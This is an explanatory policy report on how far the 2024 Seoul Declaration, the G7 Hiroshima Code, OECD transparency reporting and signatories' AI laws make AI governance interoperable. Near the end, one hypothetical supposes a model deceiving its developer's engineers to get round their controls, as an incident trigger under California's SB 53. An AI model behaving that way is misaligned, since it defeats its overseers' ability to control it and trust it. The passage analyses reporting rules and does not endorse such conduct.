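# The Seoul Declaration's promise of interoperable AI governance

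## What did the Seoul Declaration say about interoperable AI governance?

The Seoul Declaration is a short statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders met by video at the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the session, as Yang (2024) reported in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*.

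The Declaration is not a treaty and is not binding. The copy that the UK government published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) has nine numbered paragraphs and no signatures. It sets no deadline, ratification procedure or review date, and the UK government's website lists it as a "policy paper". "Signatories" is therefore a convenient but slightly loose word for the eleven parties. They make up eight legal regimes, because France, Germany and Italy apply EU law.

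The Declaration uses the word "interoperability" once, in paragraph 3, and does not define it. Engineers use the word for equipment that works together, such as phones from different makers that can call each other. Regulatory interoperability means deliberate overlap and consistency between jurisdictions' rules, so that a company's work to meet one set helps it meet another. The rules can still differ, whereas under harmonisation governments adopt the same rules.

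News coverage of the summit can confuse the Declaration with the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May. The 27 included all ten countries behind the leaders' Declaration and 17 others, among them India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The ministers also sought "interoperability", but "across AI safety activity", chiefly through partnerships between AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test AI models. They did not extend the aim to governance frameworks, so the larger group of countries did not endorse the Declaration's sentence on interoperable governance.

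### The operative words

The Seoul Declaration imposes no duties, so interpreting it depends mostly on its verbs. The leaders opened paragraph 3 by saying that they "recognise the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks". This states a belief, which a government could sincerely hold for ten years without changing any of its rules.

The leaders added a qualifier, "in line with a risk-based approach", that can be read in two ways. Under a risk-based approach, duties grow with the harm that an AI system could do, so a tool for ranking loan applicants would carry more of them than a tool for recommending films. The qualifier may describe how the leaders want to pursue interoperability, or it may describe the frameworks, in which case the sentence does not cover a government that does not grade its rules by risk. The ambiguity probably matters little, since neither reading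 creates a duty.

The rest of the paragraph concerns companies. The leaders "continue to focus on supporting the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of actions for AI developers, and they "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 AI companies made at the same summit. The paragraph doesn't connect these measures to the governments' frameworks it begins with. A company could follow the Code fully while the laws of its home country and its export markets diverged.

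Two later paragraphs address the subject but add little force. In paragraph 6, the leaders "advocate for" governance frameworks, "including risk-based approaches", that foster safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The word "including" makes a risk-based approach one acceptable kind of framework among several, which is looser than the wording of paragraph 3. In paragraph 8, they "aim to strengthen international cooperation" through existing bodies: the United Nations, the G7 and G20, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles are widely used. The leaders created no new body for interoperability and gave none of the existing ones a task with a deadline.

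The leaders never used the verb "commit" in the Declaration, so saying that they "committed to work toward" interoperable rules overstates the text. The word "Commitments" appears only in the title of the companies' pledge. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) overstates the text further by listing "moving toward a general international governance framework" among the priorities that the leaders supported. The leaders wrote of "frameworks", in the plural, and of making them fit together, which presupposes that each government keeps its own. The ministers did declare themselves "committed" to promoting AI education and widening access to AI resources, and they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the next summit, in France. They did not say they were "committed" to interoperability or set a date for it.

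The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders annexed to the Declaration, concerns a different kind of interoperability, in the science of testing. The parties said they intended to seek "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods and "overall approaches". If the British and Japanese institutes test the same model for its ability to help with a cyberattack, interoperable methods would let each interpret the other's results. The parties also mentioned exchanging evaluations or building them jointly, and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks.

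"Overall approaches" is vague enough to cover more than scientific work, and elsewhere in the annex the parties hoped that common scientific understanding would help to "align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is arguably the closest the Seoul leaders came to discussing changes to their own policies. Still, comparable test results don't change any law by themselves, and a regulator has to decide to accept them.

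### The Hiroshima Code

The leaders' one practical reference was to the Hiroshima Code, which the G7 issued on 30 October 2023. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States), and the EU takes part in its meetings. The European Commission, in *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), described the Code as "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

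The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions. Under these, developers should, among other things, test models before and after release for dangers such as helping with biological weapons or copying themselves; publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do; share information about incidents; protect model weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft; and mark AI-generated content where technically feasible. Rapson (2024), in *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, called the Code's binding language "relatively weak" and complained that the G7 asked for security controls without specifying them. The second complaint is a little harsh, because the Code does name a programme for detecting insider threats and a process for managing vulnerabilities. However, it sets no minimum standard for either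 and no consequence for firms that lack both.

The Code has an obvious limit as a way to join up governments' rules, since it states that "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". It is also a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The word "interoperable" appears in it only once, about technical standards for telling AI-generated content from other content. The Code could offer a common list that several governments might draw on when they write their own rules, and a common basis for asking companies what they do. The G7 also promised proposals for monitoring, which led to the OECD's public reporting questionnaire for companies.

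### Where the wording came from

The Seoul Declaration's phrase is nearly the same as wording the G7 had already been using for a year. Eight of the eleven signatories belong to the G7 or, like the EU, take part in it.

The earliest version is also in some ways the most practical. On 30 April 2023 the G7's digital ministers, meeting in Takasaki, Japan, adopted an action plan for "global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI". The G7 (2023) resolved to raise awareness of international technical standards for AI, help interested parties take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption. The ministers also said they would "endeavor" to promote dialogue through a workshop or roundtable on interoperability between governance frameworks, which is a modest plan, but observers can check whether it was carried out. Experts at the event could discuss risk assessment, auditing and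 "potential certification schemes".

Three weeks later the G7's leaders met in Hiroshima. In the English extracts that the Cabinet Office of Japan published in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they "stress the importance of" international discussions on AI governance and of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks". The Seoul text uses the same phrase for interoperability. At Hiroshima, however, the leaders immediately added that their approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets this to mean that the G7 was not trying to harmonise its members' policies, which seems right. The Seoul Declaration replaced "stress" with "recognise", dropped the caveat about variation, and added a reference to a risk-based approach. Its one clear gain was that Australia, South Korea and Singapore also endorsed the phrase.

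The firmest wording came a few weeks after Seoul, at the G7 summit in Apulia, Italy, from 13 to 15 June 2024, where the leaders wrote, "We will step up our efforts to enhance interoperability amongst our AI governance approaches". With "we will", the leaders promised an action, whereas "we recognise" only states a belief, and "our" makes clear whose rules they meant. They planned to do this through closer coordination as their regulatory frameworks evolve, sharing of best practices, and more regular consultation. They also said they were "committed" to deeper coordination between their AI institutes and offices. They undertook to build on the results of the Seoul summit, so it is fair to read the two texts together.

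But the Apulia leaders repeated the caveat that approaches "may vary", and they set no date or measure for interoperability either. Their communiqué was more specific on other subjects. On inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, they promised to "report in 2025 on progress made". On internet-connected devices, they said they would "promptly explore avenues towards establishing mutual recognition" of security schemes. The only AI governance work they tied to a particular month was a pilot of the reporting framework for companies, which they wanted in view of a ministers' meeting that October. The Apulia promise also covers only G7 members, so Australia, South Korea and Singapore cannot be held to it.

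### Four degrees of interoperability

None of these texts gives a way to measure how interoperable two sets of rules are, so this section uses a working scale of four degrees. No government or international body has officially adopted the scale, and real arrangements will sometimes fit partly into two degrees. A fictional company, Fernleigh, illustrates the differences. It makes software for ranking job applicants and sells it in two countries, A and B.

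1. Shared vocabulary. Both countries mean the same thing by terms such as "high-risk system" or "serious incident". Fernleigh can describe its product once and know where it stands in each place. It still has to run two sets of tests and fill in two sets of forms.

2. Crosswalks. A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one governance framework to those of another. With one to hand, Fernleigh's staff can see that B's requirement on data quality corresponds to two of A's, and that B's requirement on human oversight has no counterpart in A. This saves them reading and guesswork. It has no legal effect, so B's regulator may still reject a file that the table suggested would do.

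3. Reuse of the same evidence. B's regulator agrees to accept the bias test that Fernleigh carried out for A. The company pays for one test instead of two. B's officials still read the results and reach their own decision, and they may refuse the product.

4. Mutual recognition. Each country accepts an assessment made under the other's rules. Once Fernleigh has passed in A, B treats it as having passed in B on whatever matters the arrangement covers, without a second assessment.

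Higher degrees of interoperability demand much more of governments. A standards body, the OECD or a law firm can draw up a crosswalk without any action by a regulator. Reuse of evidence needs the regulator's consent, and mutual recognition will usually need an agreement between the two states or a change in the law, along with considerable trust in the other side's assessors. The existence of many crosswalks is therefore weak evidence that governments have changed anything. A higher degree is also not always better. If A's assessments are lax, mutual recognition brings that laxity into B, and a government may have good reasons to stop at reusing evidence. The Seoul sentence is compatible with any of the four degrees, or with none of them.

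### Why no official score exists

The Seoul leaders appointed nobody to check whether they kept their promises. The closest substitute is the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, a network of scholars and students that has rated members' compliance with G7 promises every year since 1996. Its volunteers assess only a selection of each summit's commitments. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) covers 20 of the 469 made at Apulia. *The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2024) counts 24 commitments on AI among the 469, but only one of the 20 assessed mentions AI by name.

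That commitment concerned the world of work, particularly the promise that AI would foster "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" there. Each member received +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. Seven members scored +1 and France scored 0, for an average of +0.88, which the group converts to 94%. This high score doesn't measure interoperability. A member earned +1 with four "strong actions", and Rudolph and MacKellar's examples range from retraining programmes to AI lessons in schools. Working with other countries on AI regulation was only one of many actions that could count, so the score doesn't show which members did it.

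The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024), from the previous year, does not fill the gap. It also selected 20 commitments, and the closest to interoperable AI governance was a promise to increase trust across the "digital ecosystem". The group rates G7 members on G7 texts, which leaves out three of the Seoul signatories and the Seoul Declaration itself.

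## Has Hiroshima Process reporting connected the signatories' frameworks?

The most practical result of the Hiroshima Code so far is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, a public questionnaire. Organisations that make or use advanced AI answer it voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers. By early December 2026 they had filed 60 reports in two years. Companies in several signatory countries therefore describe their work under the same headings, but the signatories' rules are no better connected, because none of their governments appears to accept a HAIP report in place of anything its own law requires.

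### How the scheme works

An organisation can report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Although the Code is addressed to developers of advanced AI, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also invites deployers and providers to report, and the first participants included a preparatory school in South Korea.

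The questions fall under seven themes, which together cover the Code's 11 actions:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on what systems can do
- internal governance and the handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
- research and investment in safety
- advancing human and global interests

The first version of the Hiroshima Process reporting framework had 39 questions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest outside assessment of the scheme. Many were in effect yes-or-no questions about an organisation's practices, and the organisation could decide how much to explain.

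Whoever files a report attests that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the rules on the OECD's reporting site, officials then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD publishes each report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", which it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

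Organisations are supposed to report again every 12 months. The only penalty in the rules is removal from the list. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses its annual report or is found to have acted inconsistently with what it reported. The OECD doesn't check the answers, so someone else, such as a journalist, a customer or a former employee, would have to find any discrepancy.

### From pilot to launch

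The G7 asked the OECD in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code. The OECD tested a draft that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries. Five of the countries were signatories (Canada, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US), and the others were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) listed improvements to make before launch, including mapping existing reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication". This was a kind of interoperability aim, but it concerned companies' paperwork and left governments' rules unchanged.

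The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It published the first reports, from 19 organisations, in April. *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) lists these organisations, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the end of the year, the total had risen to 25.

### Who has reported

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026 and received 31 reports between June and September, then four more in November. The counts below come from the OECD's table of reports, which lists one country for each organisation.

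| Country | 2025 | June–September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Australia, Italy, Singapore, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other EU countries | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 4 |

No organisation based in Britain, Italy, Australia or Singapore, four of the ten signatory countries, has chosen to report in either year. The British absence is a little surprising, since British organisations took part in the pilot. The table may understate the scheme's reach in Britain, because multinationals report from their home country. Google, for example, counts as American, although its AI laboratory DeepMind is based in London.

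Participation seems to depend a good deal on which government is promoting the scheme. Japan started the Hiroshima Process and supplied the most reports in 2025. France went from no reports to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency, when the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Italy doesn't fit the pattern, since no Italian organisation has reported even though the G7 developed the framework under Italy's presidency in 2024.

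Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks were among the nine that did not. TELUS Digital was also among the nine, but the parent company of its Canadian group did report again. The OECD could remove the nine organisations from its list because their reports are more than a year old, but those reports are still in the table. Meta has not reported in either year.

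Most of the organisations that promised to report had not done so by early December. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 of them when it launched version 2.0, and about 20 had reported. Capgemini, Zalando and Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, had not. The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, so they still have time.

Of the 24 early participants that Bogen and colleagues examined, 18 had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten staff. The organisations that joined in 2026 include AI developers and also users of AI, such as RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris.

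### What the organisations reported

The OECD analysed 20 of the 2025 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. According to its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some larger firms were trying out technical marks such as watermarks.

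Organisations drew on the OECD's AI principles and the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, when they classified risks. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, took this as a possible sign that EU rules were shaping corporate practice beyond Europe. If so, a binding law influenced the practices that companies reported. Companies may well be converging on similar practices, but the questionnaire probably recorded that convergence more than it caused it.

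Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare and harder to verify. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one dealt mainly with models. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave error rates or test scores. The Brookings Institution, which published the assessment, receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Those ties would, if anything, make the assessment kinder to corporate reporting, so its criticisms deserve some weight.

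Companies had their own reasons for taking part. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants for an OECD blog post also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Some wanted to show regulators that they were ready for future rules, while others were writing for business clients. Many said that preparing the report had helped their own departments coordinate, which is useful but has little to do with other countries' laws. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo, several participants objected strongly, arguing that rankings would discourage candour and participation.

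Version 2.0 dealt with part of the comparability problem. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo explained in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. The new form also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, and includes questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

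The answers on agents show what the new format can reveal. Russo and Choi's *Governing agentic AI* (OECD, 2026) reported that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks, and 16 explained how they cover agents in managing risk over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. This kind of assessment seems the most relevant, since a model that behaves well in isolation can still do damage once it has access to a company's payments.

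The answers come from volunteers describing themselves, so the proportions can't be applied to the whole industry. Comparable answers are still useful to a buyer or a researcher. A regulator would also need to know whether they were true, and version 2.0 did not add any checks on their substance.

### The CeSIA mapping

The most concrete evidence for interoperability comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. In June 2026 it compared version 2.0's questions with the EU AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks). According to the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and 58% "of these" have strong or partial alignment.

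Taken literally, the second percentage is 58% of the 80%, so about 46% of all the questions align at least partly with EU rules. Another 34% or so share little more than a subject with those rules, and the remaining 20% have no EU counterpart. If Ségerie and Salter meant 58% of all questions, the overlap would be larger, but that isn't what they wrote. On either reading, the figure includes partial matches, where a company may have a lot left to write.

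Both percentages are shares of HAIP's questions, so they don't measure how much of EU law a HAIP report covers. If the EU regime hypothetically contained 300 separate requirements, and each of the 46 aligned questions matched a different one, the report would touch on only about 15% of them.

Ségerie and Salter argued that a company can reuse evidence prepared for the EU in its HAIP report. This is plausible and would be convenient, but the company would save work only on the HAIP report, which is optional, and not on complying with the EU's compulsory rules. If Fernleigh, the fictional maker of hiring software, had already completed its EU file, it could produce a HAIP report fairly easily, but the EU file would be as long as before.

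A company, such as a Japanese firm preparing to enter the European market, could also start from its HAIP report. The report would provide some material, but Bogen and colleagues found most answers to be general, so the company would probably need to add a lot of detail before a European regulator could use its answers.

### Does a report count in law?

Supporters hope that one body of evidence can serve several regimes. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Paula Goldman, an executive at Salesforce, which reported in both years, described fragmented regulation as a main obstacle to the responsible adoption of AI. She said that countries define risk and transparency differently, and called for a common framework and language. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD similarly said that the new version "supports interoperability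 and consistency across the global AI landscape".

Reporting can connect the frameworks only if regulators accept the reports as evidence. Because the OECD has no power to decide what satisfies a regulator in Brussels or Seoul, it warns above its table of reports that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". Common questions may reduce the work of writing reports, but they don't change what each government requires.

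No signatory appears to have given HAIP reports legal effect. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) noted at the launch that neither the Code nor the framework rests on binding law. In June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, asked the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process*. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues were still urging governments to consider counting a good report in a company's favour in procurement, partnership or funding decisions. These requests suggest that governments were not already doing such things. The evidence is indirect, however, and a ministry may have taken a report into account in a tender without announcing it.

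Governments have mostly offered the scheme political support. Japan launched the HAIP Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that back the Hiroshima Process, and by March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions, according to CAIDP. A companion body of 38 organisations, most of them companies, helps recruit developers to the reporting framework. The Friends Group gives the Code a much wider audience than the G7 or the Seoul signatories could alone, but joining is voluntary and doesn't show that a country has changed its rules. Nor does it guarantee that a country's companies can report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations the eligibility rules excluded, among them Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, though they were unsure about three that belong to the EU.

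On the working scale of four degrees, HAIP reporting provides some shared vocabulary. The common headings help, but participants in the 2025 round used words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses, and the researchers who interviewed them recommended a glossary. CeSIA's mapping is a crosswalk between HAIP's voluntary questionnaire and EU law, one of the signatories' eight legal regimes. If other organisations matched Japanese or Korean law to the same questions, companies could compare those laws with the EU's through HAIP.

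The scheme does not reach the next degree, reuse of the same evidence, because no signatory's regulator appears to have agreed to it. The reuse that Ségerie and Salter describe is a company copying from its own files, which requires nobody's permission. To go further, a signatory would have to specify which HAIP answers its regulator will accept as evidence, and the regulator would presumably want those answers checked first.

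## How far do the signatories' own rules fit together?

The signatories' rules cover many of the same subjects but are much less alike in legal force. A developer that releases one model in several of their markets can probably reuse most of its test results, but it still has to check in each market whether the law covers the model, what it must file and which incidents it must report. There is little sign that the Declaration produced the existing overlap.

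### The eight regimes

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU as they stood on 15 August 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider group up to 30 July. The entries below are current to mid-August for Japan, Singapore and the US, and to the end of July for the UK, Canada and Australia.

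| Regime | Main instrument | Binding? | How risk is graded | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (with France, Germany and Italy) | AI Act | Yes | Four levels by use, plus a tier for the most powerful general-purpose models | Administrative fines | Model duties apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | "High-impact" uses, generative AI and very large models | Up to 30 million won | In effect since 22 January 2026; fines mostly on hold for at least a year |
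| Japan | AI Promotion Act | A statute that works through guidance | Left to guidance | None on companies | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools | No, apart from some narrower laws | Left to guidance | None under the frameworks | In use; framework for AI agents added in January 2026 |
| United States | No general federal statute; state laws such as California's SB 53 | State laws only | In California, by training compute and the developer's revenue | Set by each state | President revoked the 2023 federal order in January 2025 |
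| United Kingdom | Existing regulators and sector laws | Sector laws only | By sector | Under sector laws | No general AI law |
| Canada | National strategy and a voluntary code | No general AI law | No general legal grading | None under a general AI law | AI bill lapsed; no replacement enacted |
| Australia | Guidance and sector laws | Sector laws only | By sector | Under sector laws | No general AI law |

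The EU AI Act is the most demanding of these. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from minimal risk to a top level of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, which would include Fernleigh's product. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not suspend the duties on general-purpose AI models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe.

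South Korea's law is the closest in structure to the EU's. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists recruitment among the "high-impact" uses, so Fernleigh would need a risk management plan and human supervision there too. But the Korean duties took effect almost two years before the EU's will, and they are lighter. Lawyers quoted in the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* noted that Korea has no blanket bans and that only six of the Act's 43 articles impose obligations on businesses.

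South Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a company that breaks the high-impact rules risks this fine only if it ignores a corrective order. The science ministry has also put off fines and most investigations for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life. The US International Trade Administration describes this as part of a "minimum regulation" approach.

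Japan's Act imposes no fines, but the government issues guidance, asks companies for information and can disclose what it finds. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so they may be under more pressure than the lack of fines suggests. Singapore's main tools, a framework for generative AI and a testing toolkit called AI Verify, are both voluntary.

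In the US, most binding AI rules come from the states. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December. A presidential order that month opposed state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that such laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them. This makes the US hard to assess as a signatory, since the federal government, not California, agreed to the Declaration.

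Britain, Canada and Australia have no general AI statute. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit. Canada came closest to a general law, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when the parliamentary session ended (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect another attempt, and said the country's voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers haven't signed it. Australia's binding rules cover particular sectors, such as online safety.

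### One model in four markets

Calloway, a fictional American developer, wants to release the same chatbot model in the EU, California, South Korea and Japan. It first has to find out which laws cover the model. Three of the four jurisdictions use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of how powerful it is.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", although the developer can argue otherwise. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ and puts its main duties on developers whose revenue also exceeds a set level. South Korea uses 10²⁶ as well, but also requires that the model use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. Japan has no threshold.

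If Calloway's model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but would not count as a frontier model in California or as large-scale AI in South Korea. Calloway would still have to tell Korean users that they were dealing with generative AI and label the output. South Korea's law covers foreign systems that affect users in the country, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, more models will fall between these thresholds.

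A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would pass all three thresholds, and Calloway would then owe three different kinds of risk assessment (assuming that it also met California's revenue test and Korea's two extra conditions):

- In the EU it must assess systemic risks and red-team the model. It can use the EU's code of practice to help show compliance. The code covers dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons.
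- In California it must publish a framework and then follow it. The framework has to explain how Calloway tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model crosses a danger threshold.
- In South Korea it must send the science ministry the results of its work to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life.

Japan requires no such assessment for an ordinary release. If Calloway sold the model to the Japanese government, a June 2026 procurement guideline would require testing beforehand and new checks after any major update.

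Calloway can reuse its raw evidence. Its compute records and a test of whether the model helps with cyberattacks could both support the EU assessment, illustrate the Californian framework and go into the Korean file. The written assessments will be harder to reuse, because Korean law mentions critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability but none of the catastrophic dangers in the EU's code. A file focused on biological weapons would give the Korean ministry too little material on rights.

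All this reuse happens inside the company, as it did when CeSIA matched HAIP questions to EU law. None of the four laws appears to give legal weight to an assessment made under another. The EU has a model for doing so in its 2026 amendments, which allow the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where certain other EU product laws already give equal protection, but not where foreign laws do.

The signatories' rules on incident reporting fit together worst. California requires a report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. South Korea's Act creates no reporting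 channel. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, from Baker Botts, describes a draft notice, then still out for consultation, that would require reports within seven days. Japan places no general duty on developers.

The definitions of an incident differ as well. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found that both the EU and California mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. If a thief copied Calloway's model weights and nobody had yet been hurt, neither law would normally require a report. If the model deceived Calloway's engineers to get round their controls, without injuring anyone, California could require one, because this is the only trigger in SB 53 that needs no confirmed harm. The EU's statutory definition would not cover it, and its voluntary code mentions near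 misses but lets the developer judge whether they matter enough to report. Conversely, a serious breach of fundamental rights can count as an incident in the EU but would probably fall outside California's list. Calloway could keep one incident log, but its lawyers would have to check every entry against each definition.

### What the mapping of 20 jurisdictions found

Schwab and colleagues tested how common these gaps are. They chose 20 "AI middle powers", which they defined as jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, and read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who bears the duty under each provision and whether it is binding. They also recorded where a full search found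 no provision. They used an AI model to find many of the provisions, then checked each against the source.

The sample includes nine of the eleven Seoul signatories: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. It excludes the US, which hosts frontier developers, and doesn't list Italy, although EU law applies there. The results therefore cover seven of the eight regimes. They also cover countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya that did not agree to the Declaration.

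Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, according to the paper's abstract. Its conclusion gives fifteen, leaving out subnational governments. But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, the UK 12, South Korea eight and Japan none. These totals can mean little for a developer like Calloway. All 12 of the UK's binding provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

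The abstract also states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. This is not quite consistent with the paper's section on evaluation, which counts Article 30 of South Korea's Act as such a duty. South Korea therefore looks like a borderline case, while the other signatories in the sample clearly have nothing comparable. Most have set up institutes that can test models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results.

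These figures show which subjects governments have covered and how binding their rules are, but not whether two governments' duties are compatible, which Schwab and colleagues list as a question for future work. The categories also come partly from the EU AI Act, the OECD and the Hiroshima Process, which favors the EU in any comparison. I expect a framework built from Singapore's or Japan's documents would make the EU look somewhat less complete, but those countries' guidance would still be voluntary.

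### Do companies carry EU rules abroad?

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies follow them worldwide because one system costs less to run than two, and other governments copy them. EU policymakers counted on this effect when they wrote the AI Act, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought large US technology firms with high-risk systems were particularly likely to follow EU rules worldwide.

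Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that AI rules will spread abroad as the EU's data protection law did. To comply with that law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation to European customers and the minimum to others. This adds little cost because the expensive part is building the model.

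Iradukunda (2025), also summarised there, argues the opposite for the most powerful models. A company that signs the EU's code of practice would apply the code's safety measures worldwide, because they apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

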